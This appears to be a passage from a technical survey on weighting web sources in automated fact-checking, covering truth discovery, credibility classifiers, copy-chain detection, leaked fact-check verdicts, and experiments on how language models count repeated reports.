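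*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested a pool that broke the last condition. Six of its 13 agents used the same weak model and scored only 43% to 49% on a general knowledge test. Standard truth discovery ranked this group as the most reliable and did worse than giving every agent an equal vote. Counting agents with the same model as roughly one vote raised accuracy from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000 questions. But across 2,852 smaller pools, this discounting helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without known answers.

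A few known answers can help a great deal. With 20 labelled questions, choosing the best agent beat every method of combining agents on three of the four benchmarks. A web grader can't rely on one site for everything, but it can use labelled claims to set the weights, and the result depends on how it uses them. Suppose the developer knows the correct opening year and length of Harrow Bridge. If the method fixes those two answers but still scores sources on all five questions, the brochure sites match three of the five and outvote the newspaper on the builder by 6 points to 3. If it scores sources only on the two known answers, the brochure sites get negative weights and Pell wins. Two questions are far too few for a real system, but the example shows how agreement on unlabelled questions can outweigh the labels.

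### Other biases in the scores

Many sources make too few checkable claims for a stable score. In Google's collection, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five facts. A source that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting all of five claims right and a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right, so its score could easily be 100% or 60%. Dong and colleagues addressed this by combining small pages from the same website. Another remedy is to add some imaginary claims to every source's record. If ten are added and eight of them count as correct, a perfect score on five real claims becomes 13 out of 15, or 87%. The same adjustment hardly affects a source with hundreds of real claims.

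Leaving questions unanswered can also raise a score. In the first bridge example, the engineering society got a higher weight than the newspaper after round 1 only because it had no answer about the builder, the one question that the vote got wrong.

Scores built on easy facts can mislead when the grader applies them to disputed ones. A shop selling herbal remedies may be right about its address, its prices and the Latin names of plants, but wrong about what the plants cure. If most of the questions concern names and addresses, its medical claims will get a high weight. Scoring each subject separately would reduce the problem, but each score would be based on fewer facts. Rozza and colleagues leave unanimous questions out of their estimates, so sources get no credit for answers that every source gives. In the brochure example, however, this would make the weights worse. The newspaper would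 match the winner on none of the three remaining questions, and its weight would fall from 1 to −1, so its support for 1934 would count against the correct date.

The newspaper's low score shows how the method penalises an honest dissenter. The method can also lower the score of the first outlet to report that a company has changed its chief executive, until other sources report the change. A grader using the scores may then reject the new fact and support the outdated one. Even after other sources report the change, the scores stay the same until the developer runs the estimation again, because RA-RAG calculates them in advance. A developer can look for such cases by manually checking some of the claims on which the lowest-scoring sources disagreed with the majority.

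## Predicting credibility from a site's content, links and background

Truth discovery can score a source only if the source covers many of the same questions as other sources, and most websites don't. But every site has text and an address, and many have links from other sites or a documented history. A developer can train a model to predict existing ratings from these features, then apply it to unrated sites. The predicted scores would replace the single default weight, which could not produce correct verdicts on both Harrow Bridge claims.

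### Text and site features

Later work followed the approach of Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2018) in *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources*. They took 1,066 sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rated 542 of them high for factual reporting, 268 mixed and 256 low. They collected 10 to 100 articles from each site, measured 141 features of the text, such as readability, sentiment and the use of words expressing certainty, and averaged the results for each site.

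The study also used each site's Wikipedia page, Twitter account, traffic and web address. An address can reveal an impostor, such as ABCnews.com.co, which posed as ABC News. The researchers trained a standard classifier on four-fifths of the sites and used it to predict the ratings of the rest, rotating the groups until they had tested every site.

| Features used | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
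| None (always answer "high") | 50.8% | 0.22 |
| Web traffic | 50.8% | 0.22 |
| Web address | 53.3% | 0.39 |
| Twitter account | 54.8% | 0.48 |
| Whether the site has a Wikipedia page | 59.1% | 0.44 |
| Contents of the Wikipedia page | 62.3% | 0.56 |
| Text of the articles | 64.4% | 0.58 |
| All features | 65.5% | 0.60 |

Even with every feature, the classifier misclassified about a third of the sites. Including whether a site had a Wikipedia page raised accuracy by 8 points, which makes sense because established outlets are more likely to have one. But this feature also counts against a small, careful newspaper without a page. When a Wikipedia page calls a site satirical or unreliable, the classifier is partly copying the editors' opinion.

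The 141 text features measure how an article is written, not whether its statements are true. A false story in sober newspaper prose can therefore score well, and a local historian's accurate but clumsy page can score badly. Language models may have a similar weakness. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding AI Judgment* that the models' credibility ratings are associated with particular linguistic features. Polished prose is also a weaker sign of reliability than it was in 2018, because anyone can now generate it.

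### Sharing networks

How people share a site's pages is harder to fake than its style. Keßler and colleagues studied sharing on Telegram, a messaging service with large public groups, using 24,658 English-language chats and 6,106 news sites. They linked two sites if the same chats shared both more often than chance would predict, given how popular the sites were and how many sites each chat shared. They used Lin and colleagues' composite scores to label sites as unreliable (below 0.33), questionable (0.33 to 0.66) or reliable (above 0.66).

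The scores of linked sites were weakly correlated (0.22). To use this pattern, the researchers trained graph neural networks, which combine each site's features with those of its neighbours, on 4,884 sites and tested them on another 1,222. The best network classified 63% of the test sites correctly, compared with 55% for an ordinary neural network that used the same text features without the links. When both networks had only data on how widely and how suddenly a site's pages spread, the figures were 53% and 47%.

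These scores are less impressive given that a program labelling every site "questionable" would be right 45% of the time, since 549 of the test sites had that label. Averaging the neighbours' scores gave 38%. The links therefore add useful information to the text but are a poor guide alone. The best network recognised 101 of the 171 unreliable sites, but only 42 without text.

Rating sites by a sharing network also makes a site's rating depend on who shares it. If conspiracy chats often share a medical journal's papers to misrepresent them, the journal gains unreliable neighbours in the network for reasons unrelated to its own reliability. Sites that few people share have too few links. In the training set, 310 sites had no links beyond what chance could explain, and a new site has no links at all. An engineering society's page about a bridge would probably never appear in such a network.

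### Judging a site by its articles over time

Eldifrawi and colleagues designed their system, DCEF, for new sites. It receives a site's articles and their dates, but not the site's name. DCEF uses Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to check whether each article is factual, politically biased or propagandistic, and whether its headline is deceptive. To check whether an article is factual, the model compares it with evidence from Google.

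DCEF then gives recent articles more weight, since a site's standards can change:

weight = 1 / (year of newest article − year of this article + 1)

For each kind of judgment, it adds up the weights of the articles in each category and divides by the total. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests, turns these shares into a rating of low, medium or high credibility.

The researchers tested DCEF on 300 sites, 100 from each of Media Bias/Fact Check's three credibility levels, with 25,141 articles in all. In cross-validation, it matched the published rating for 88.4% of the sites, compared with 83.4% when articles were not weighted by date. The share of factual articles was the most important feature, followed by the share of articles free of propaganda. Page design had no influence, and popularity had almost none.

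A separate test used 60 sites, half of them new, whose articles had all appeared after Llama 3.3's release. DCEF rated 55 of the 60 correctly (92%), so its accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the model having seen the articles.

DCEF weights articles by date, which can give one article too much influence. It had only five articles from act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article gets a weight of 1 and each older one gets 1/10, so the newest article accounts for 71% of the total. Llama wrongly classified it as factual, and that one mistake moved the site from medium to high credibility. The dataset had only one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral, so DCEF rated the site's credibility high, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low. Among the errors the researchers examined, every misclassified site had fewer than eight articles.

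A developer who uses this method should therefore collect more than eight recent articles per site, and must check all of them before giving the site a weight. These checks rely on Google results, so a widely copied error can also distort the site's rating.

### Unreliable pages and leaked verdicts

A grader can also classify each page as it arrives. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) introduces CREDULE, a dataset built for this purpose. It contains 91,632 articles from 2016 to 2022, in three classes of about 30,000 each: credible, unreliable and fact-checked. The fact-checked class represents leaked evidence, which comes from a published fact-check and so may reveal the verdict.

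The EVVER-Net classifier labelled 79.5% of articles correctly from the title alone and 89.0% from the full text. Adding Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the sites raised these figures to 91.5% and 94.4%. The increase is less informative than it looks, because the credible and unreliable articles mostly got their labels from the reputation of the site that published them, so a site's rating partly reveals an article's label. Baly and colleagues had already warned that labelling every article by its publisher is acceptable for training a model but not for testing one.

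Chrysidis and colleagues then ran the text-only classifier on the evidence in five datasets that researchers use to train and test fact-checkers.

| Dataset | Evidence | Classified as leaked | Classified as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | Fact-checkers' reasons for their verdicts | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| MOCHEG | Passages from fact-checking articles | 83.6% | 14.0% |
| FACTIFY, refuted claims | Articles from fact-checking sites | 95.0% | 1.5% |
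| FACTIFY, other claims | Articles from credible news sites | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| VERITE | Titles of pages found on the web | 35.3% | 22.1% |
| NewsCLIPpings+ | Titles of pages found on the web | 14.1% | 21.4% |

The source of the evidence is known for the first four rows, so they show how well the classifier works. In MOCHEG, the classifier labeled 14% of the passages unreliable although all of them came from fact-checkers, perhaps because fact-checks quote the false claims they reject. In FACTIFY, it misclassified 12% of the articles from credible news sites. Only the last two rows matter for web search, and for those the classifier had only titles, which it classifies less accurately. The true rates of unreliable evidence could be well below a fifth.

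Leaked evidence inflates an automated fact-checker's score because the model can copy the verdict, as it can from PolitiFact's summaries. FACTIFY allows a subtler shortcut. It pairs refuted claims with articles from fact-checking sites and other claims with ordinary news, so a model can learn to predict "refuted" whenever the evidence reads like a fact-check, without comparing it with the claim.

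Suppose 40% of the claims in a test have leaked verdicts, and a grader gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the others. It scores 74% overall, but its accuracy on new claims, which nobody has checked yet, will be closer to 60%. Leaks can also make source weighting look better than it is. If fact-checking sites have high credibility scores, weighting gives their verdicts more influence, which raises accuracy only on claims that have already been checked.

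Removing the original fact-check from the search results isn't enough to prevent leaks, because other outlets report its verdict and other fact-checkers examine the same claim. A classifier such as EVVER-Net can catch some of these pages, but Chrysidis and colleagues did not test how filtering with it affects an automated fact-checker's accuracy. They expected removing leaks to lower accuracy and removing unreliable pages to raise it. Leaks should be filtered out only in tests, because an automated fact-checker in everyday use should draw on a good fact-check if one exists.

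### Media background checks

A media background check gives the reasons that a single credibility score leaves out. It is a short written account of an outlet's ownership, record and bias, which a person or a model can read alongside the evidence. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) proposed generating these accounts automatically. He collected 6,709 reports written by Media Bias/Fact Check's volunteers, removed their ratings, and used the remaining text as examples of what a background check should contain.

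His system searched Google afresh for every outlet, which costs money and gives different results over time. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, replaced the live search with a fixed collection of 21,921 documents about 200 outlets. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each outlet, they search Google for its name with the word "news" and one of five topics: funding, ownership, bias, endorsements or general description. They save the top ten results for each query.
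2. To write a check, a keyword search picks up to 30 of the saved documents for each of six topics.
3. A question-answering model looks in those documents for passages that answer a set question, such as how the outlet is funded.
4. A language model drafts a background check from memory, then revises it with the passages, one at a time.

Nichols and colleagues compared the generated checks with the volunteers' reports. Fact recall is the share of facts in a volunteer's report that the generated check also gives, and the error rate is the share it contradicts. The table shows five of the eight models they tested.

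| Model | Fact recall from memory | Fact recall with documents | Error rate from memory | Error rate with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.7% | 27.0% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.5% | 10.4% |

If a report contains 25 facts, a typical check would include about seven, contradict two and omit 16. The documents helped little. The largest gain was 3 points, for GPT-5 mini, whose checks became twice as long. These gains may overstate the benefit, because the collection included the pages that the volunteers had cited. Schlichtkrull's earlier results with live search were similar, with recall rising from 22.7% to 26.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 24.4% to 25.1% for a small Llama model.

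The measure is imperfect. When Schlichtkrull scored the volunteers' reports against themselves, recall was 84.1% instead of 100%, and the error rate was 3.4% instead of zero. The measure also gives no credit for true facts that the volunteers left out. But Schlichtkrull found real omissions when he read ten checks closely. Seven left out the names of important people, such as the editor, and three left out failed fact-checks, which bear directly on reliability.

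An incomplete check can still help a reader. Schlichtkrull asked 11 researchers to answer questions using two web pages that disagreed. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), they rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with a generated check and 2.88 without one.

The generated checks are least informative for obscure outlets. Nichols and a colleague scored 108 of them by hand on a scale from 0 to 3. Of the 34 about local news outlets, 71% scored 1 or lower for how much they revealed about credibility. A check on *The Jackson Sun*, a local newspaper, included the fact that the paper had no public record of failing a fact-check. The paper may be accurate, or fact-checkers may never have looked at it. A grader will overrate rarely examined outlets if it treats that sentence as praise, and underrate them if it treats a lack of information as a warning.

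Updating a check can also make it worse. In seven of its 27 checks, Mistral 7B dropped earlier points during revision, in one case replacing nine facts about a Tulsa television station with the note "same as previous response". Llama 3.3 wrote that a Boston station had no notable failed fact-checks, then added that a series on media bias had cited the station for distorting facts. The prompt barred the models from deleting anything, so both statements remained.

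Background checks also rely on web pages that someone could have written to mislead. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that checking those pages would require background checks on their publishers, and so on indefinitely. The process has to stop at sources that the user already trusts.

### Asking a language model for a rating

Having a language model rate a site takes much less work. Yang and Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025). They gave each model only a site's address and instructed it to return a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it did not recognize the site. They compared the results with Lin and colleagues' composite scores for 7,523 sites.

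Only 3,077 of the sites received a score from all nine models. For these sites, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the composite but 0.79 with each other. The models probably learned from many of the same web pages, so averaging their scores will not remove the errors they share.

Larger models more often reported having no information about a site, especially an unpopular one, while smaller models were more likely to guess. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org. A grader that uses a model's ratings should therefore allow "unknown" as an answer and check that the model has identified the right organisation.

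Later results look much better. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, asked three open models to rate the credibility of 47 outlets. The models' ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.80 to 0.84 for American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. But the outlets were prominent enough to appear in national opinion surveys, and the models may simply have reproduced ratings from their training data. Two of the three sometimes named Media Bias/Fact Check in their explanations.

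Less familiar sites remain difficult to rate. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge to rate their 60 sites with recent articles. It rated 56% of them correctly, where guessing among three levels would give 33%. They also tested a method from *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, which combines a model's answers to a series of questions based on professional fact-checkers' criteria. It correctly predicted the factual-reporting ratings of 85% of the 300 sites, but most of its errors were on the 30 new ones. DCEF, which reads the articles, reached 95% on the same task.

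Model ratings can lean politically as well. Yang and Menczer subtracted the composite score from each model's score for 2,683 sites with a known American audience. For seven of the nine models, the difference was higher for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones. Telling the models to answer as a political independent reduced the lean, but four still showed one. Telling them to answer as a Republican reversed the lean in every model. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics could therefore change which sources it rates as credible.

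Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared the models' credibility ratings with surveys of the public. For American outlets, the ratings correlated at 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats' views and at −0.24 to −0.01 with Republicans'. The gap between the parties was wider for Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which correlated at 0.72 and −0.47. The models' lean may therefore come partly from agreeing with the experts, but that cannot explain Yang and Menczer's result, because they measured departures from expert scores.

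### What predicted scores inherit

Nearly all these studies take their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check or from the composite that includes it. A model with 90% accuracy therefore matches the raters' opinion 90% of the time, which may differ from how often it identifies accurate sites. A model that learns to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating will also apply the raters' preferences for political balance, traffic and age to sites they never saw. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), on how models that read images and text judge news brands, treats agreement with these ratings as agreement with one professional standard, which is disputed and centred on English-language media.

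The labels for the Telegram study are a further step removed from accuracy, because some of the ratings behind the composite are themselves predictions.

The sites in the training data are also mostly news sites, so a model has little basis for judging the museums, shops, agencies and clubs among a grader's unrated sites. None of the tests included enough such sites to show how accurately a model would rate them, and none of the classifiers' tests measured how much of the reliability gap a predicted score closes.

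Test sets also contain a much higher proportion of unreliable sites than a typical search is likely to return. Suppose a model recognises 90% of unreliable sites and wrongly flags 8% of the others. In a set of 300 sites with 100 unreliable ones, it flags 106 sites, of which 90 (85%) are unreliable. Among 1,000 unrated sites with only 50 unreliable ones, it flags 121, of which 45 (37%) are unreliable. The other 76 are reliable sites that would lose weight, and small or unfamiliar ones are likely to be overrepresented among them. A developer can limit the damage by moving a site's weight only part of the way from the default towards its predicted score, and by checking a sample of the flagged sites by hand.

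## Requiring several independent sources to agree

A credibility score rates each site separately, so it cannot show that three sites took the same wrong date from one old brochure. Truth discovery relies on agreement, so it gave such sites more weight. A grader can guard against this by counting the independent sources behind a claim instead of the pages that repeat it.

### Why agreement counts only when errors are separate

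Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two sites that are each right 70% of the time both support it. If they investigated separately, the chance that the claim is true rises to 84.5%, because two correct reports (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) are much more likely than two mistaken ones (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If the second site copied the first, the chance is 70%, the same as with one site alone.

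*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) uses this case to prove that no single rule can give the right probability both times if its only inputs are the reports' content and each site's accuracy. The best compromise, about 77%, is off by 7 points each time. Similar wording can hint at copying, but two reporters at the same press conference may write nearly identical sentences, and a language model can retell one article in new words. A grader therefore also needs information about where the reports came from, such as agency credits, dates and ownership.

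*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) traces this principle to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. It also describes how medieval Muslim scholars assessed sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. They graded the chain of people who had passed on a saying by its least reliable member, and only a separate chain could raise the grade.

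### The effective number of sources

Most reports are neither exact copies nor fully independent. If the errors of k equally accurate reports have a correlation of ρ with each other, the reports are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Five reports with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent reports. Adding more reports with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here.

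| Correlation between errors | Value of 5 reports | Value of 50 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit exists because reports that use the same source share its error. Bara gives the source's error a variance of σ² and each report's own reading error a variance of ν². Averaging k reports leaves a variance of σ² + ν²/k, so extra reports reduce only the second part. The correlation between two reports' errors is the source's share of the variance in a single report, σ²/(σ² + ν²). If five websites take the length of Harrow Bridge from one guidebook, comparing them can expose a typing error on one site, but it can't correct an error in the guidebook.

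Here ρ measures how strongly the sources' errors are correlated, not how often the sources agree. Two highly accurate independent sources agree on nearly every claim because both are usually right, but their ρ is still zero. A developer can estimate ρ only on claims with known answers.

The formula is exact for measurements with normally distributed errors and the same correlation between every pair. For yes-or-no reports, it slightly overestimates how many independent reports they are worth. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3, each right 65% of the time, are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

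Bara also tested what happens when a program ignores the correlation. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue, and the program combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, the range contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, the range was far too narrow and contained it only 26.3% of the time. When the calculation allowed for the shared memo, that rate stayed between 85% and 94%. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the two calculations performed equally well.

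Even the better calculation was somewhat overconfident because the model tended to repeat its reading errors, which had a correlation of 0.72 across repeated readings of the same memo. A grader that uses one judging model to read every page may have a similar problem, even when the pages are independent.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

In 2009, Dong and colleagues studied copying between web sources. *Data Fusion* (2015) defines copying broadly, as any case where two sources take the same part of their data from a common origin, directly or through others. Two sites can therefore count as copying even if neither took data from the other.

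The method detects copying by looking for shared mistakes, since accurate sources agree even when they work independently. Suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work independently, they will both give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 10). If one copies everything from the other, these figures become 80% and 20%. A shared right answer is 1.25 times as likely under copying as under independence, while a shared wrong answer is 50 times as likely and two shared wrong answers are 2,500 times as likely.

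To detect copying, the program first has to identify which answers are mistakes. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) estimates them in repeated rounds, as truth discovery does, so it can fail in the same way. If the first round marks a widely copied brochure's errors as true, the program can no longer use those shared errors, which are the strongest sign of copying.

Like truth discovery, the method also needs many answers from each source, while a grader usually retrieves a page to check just one claim.

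### How often news reports are copies

News articles give a program much more text to compare. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched for near-copies in a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. The program broke the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linked articles from different outlets that shared most of these sequences. It linked 37,705 articles (18.9%) to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many articles' copies.

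Linked articles form a copy chain, a group of reports that repeat one original report. The researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs to see why the copies existed.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Same owner | 40 |
| Syndicated material, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Republished from another outlet | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

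All 27 false matches came from shared boilerplate, such as login notices. Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97%. An AI assistant drafted these classifications, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and always agreed with each other on whether one report depended on another.

Fewer than half of the real copies were agency stories. A grader that merged only articles with the same agency credit would miss most of the others, including the same article printed under different names by two newspapers that share an owner.

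### How judging models respond to copies

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat such copies as extra evidence. They asked four models whether 80 false claims about people were true, inventing the people and the outlets so that the answers could not be in the models' training data. Each prompt contained one report of a claim, several identical reprints from different outlets, or several differently worded reports. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one agency story.

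| Model | 1 report | 3 reprints | 3 reprints with note | 10 reprints with note | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 51% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 57% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Two extra reprints raised the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 21% to 90%, and the note made no significant difference. Results for Llama 3.2 were similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could hardly increase its acceptance of false claims.

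With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, which looks perfect but is an overcorrection. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, and the model accepted 64% of the claims when it saw one report. With the note, it also rejected true claims about invented people. It treated the note as a warning against the claim instead of a correction to the number of sources, so a mistaken note could make a grader reject accurate news.

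For Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, a plain table listing each report's original source worked better than the note, cutting acceptance to 42% and 49%. Neither the table nor the note affected phi4. By late 2026 none of these four models was among the strongest available, so a developer should repeat the test on the model the grader uses.

### Showing the model one report per chain

Removing the copies before the judging model sees them is more dependable. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each false claim came with ten copies. The program had a 92% chance of catching each copy, the rate they had measured on lightly edited reprints. The model saw either every report or only the earliest report from each detected chain.

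| Model | False claims accepted: all reports | False claims accepted: one per chain | True claims accepted: all reports | True claims accepted: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies lowered acceptance of false claims by 10 to 24 points and of true claims by at most about 4 points. Some true claims lost support because repetition, a bad reason to accept a claim, was also part of why the models had accepted them.

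The researchers also tried a rule with no judging model, which accepted any claim that appeared in two separate chains. It accepted 57% of the copied false claims. The rule fails because every copy that the program misses looks like a second source. The probability of catching all ten copies is only 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, so at least one gets through 57% of the time:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

To bring that below 5%, the program would have to detect at least 99.5% of copies. Someone spreading a false claim could also defeat the rule by publishing more copies.

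### Reworded copies

The program compares wording, so it fails to detect rewritten copies. Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, keeping every fact and name, and the program linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried comparing names and numbers. For two reports on a similar topic, their test calculates

novelty = items that appear only in the later report / all items in the later report

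where the items are mainly names, places, dates and amounts. (It also counts quotations, but they turned out to add nothing.) If an article on Harrow Bridge contains five such items and an earlier article contains four of them, its novelty is 0.2. The test treats anything below 0.4 as a copy, on the theory that a reporter who investigated separately would have found new people and figures.

The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% of rewrites when phi4 added invented details to make them look original. A standard measure of shared vocabulary separated rewrites from independent reports about as well as the test did.

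The test did much worse when journalists had written their own articles from the same agency story or press release, which is how people normally reuse material. It recognised only 11 of 63 such cases (17%). Journalists usually add a local name or a new figure, which makes the article look independent even if the disputed claim came straight from the press release. A grader could do better by checking whether the names and figures attached to the claim itself are new, though the study did not test this.

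In the last experiment, the researchers inserted claims into real articles and ran both detectors on them.

| Claims | phi4: all reports | phi4: one per chain | Llama 3.2: all reports | Llama 3.2: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, with rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, with rewrites containing invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
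| False, from two sources acting together | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row is too favourable because the researchers found those reprints with the same text-matching program. The rows on rewrites do not have this flaw, but they reuse rewrites of just 20 articles. Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer true claims, so how many true claims are lost by removing copies depends heavily on how much the judging model had relied on repetition.

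### Several reports from one study

Reports can share a source without sharing much text. A single clinical trial may produce a main paper, a safety analysis and a long-term follow-up. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link such papers and count them as one study, while keeping useful information from each.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models do the same. One claim they used was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. They first gave the model the main paper from a trial called STRIVE, then offered either a later analysis of STRIVE or a paper from a separate trial, ARISE.

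When asked directly which of the two papers came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 10 of 10 calls for all three treatments in the original test. But when it had to weigh the evidence with the second STRIVE paper added, in separate calls, it marked that paper as independent confirmation in 5 of 5 calls. It made the same mistake every time for the other two treatments. It always recognised exact repeats of a passage, so its difficulty was with new text from a study already in the evidence.

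The researchers later tested two more treatments, and GPT-5.5 made the mistake in 4 of 5 calls for each. When the prompt supplied study identifiers and told the model to combine evidence by trial, it never made the mistake and still gave credit to the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the mistake in every call.

These results cover only five treatments, because repeated calls on the same papers test consistency and don't add cases. The mistake also might not change a verdict, since one good trial may be enough to support a claim. It matters when a grader requires two independent sources, because two papers from one trial would then pass. In medicine, a grader can often prevent this in code by matching trial registration numbers, but news stories have no such numbers.

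Grouping also has to preserve what each report adds. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words of evidence, either as one record or as four. Splitting text from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The way a grader divides pages into records can therefore change the verdict even when the words stay the same.

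In the same study, including all four passages from a source in one record had more effect than including only the first. Keeping only the earliest report in a chain, as Metales and colleagues did, can therefore throw away useful details. A grader can instead combine the distinct passages from a chain into one record.

Two articles may also share a source for one claim but not for another. For example, two reporters might take a bridge's opening date from the same brochure but each measure its length themselves. The grader should therefore group reports separately for each atomic claim.

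### When counting each source once loses evidence

Shao and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler alternative to all this, an instruction to count each source once, on problems where they could calculate the exact answer. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources with three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied the correlation between one source's reports from 0, where each report made separate errors, to 1, where all three were effectively copies. The prompt stated these figures, and the models had to give the probability that the answer was yes.

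The models were instructed to use only the earliest report from each source. This is correct when the reports are copies, but it discards evidence when their errors are independent. Starting from even odds, one report supporting a claim raises its probability to 65%, while three with independent errors raise it to 86.5%.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. Both followed it faithfully when it was added. This raised their average squared error by 0.044 when the sources' errors were separate, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. When the sources were exact copies, the instruction made no difference to either model, because both had already discounted the copies properly.

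Weaker models responded differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to repeated reports. The instruction raised its squared error by 0.030 when errors were separate and lowered it by 0.030 when the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction, but its squared error still fell by 0.014 with separate errors because its original answers had been poor.

A more careful note worked better for the strong models. It said that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It never made any of the four models noticeably worse. But these models had the exact correlation, which a web grader never has. Opus and Sol gave the exact answer much less often when they had a verbal description of the dependence instead of the figures.

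A developer can test such an instruction without knowing any correlations by having the grader judge the same labelled claims with and without it, stating a probability each time. The better version has the lower Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The result applies only to that model and prompt, and to claims whose sources overlap to a similar degree.

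### What searching several collections adds

Removing copies can leave a grader with only one source, even if there are others it didn't find. Searching several collections may find them. *Contradiction to Consensus* compared the combined evidence from Wikipedia, PubMed and Google with the evidence from each alone, using five language models.

On AVeriTeC's real-world claims, merging evidence from Google, Wikipedia and PubMed raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy from 44% with Google alone to 57%, and Mistral's from 44% to 52%. Two of the other models did not improve. On a set of health claims, the merged evidence did about as well as Google alone. On LIAR, a set of political claims, it lowered accuracy for all five models by 9 to 12 points compared with Google alone. Wikipedia and PubMed contained little relevant to these claims, so their passages may have kept the models from using Google's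 better ones.

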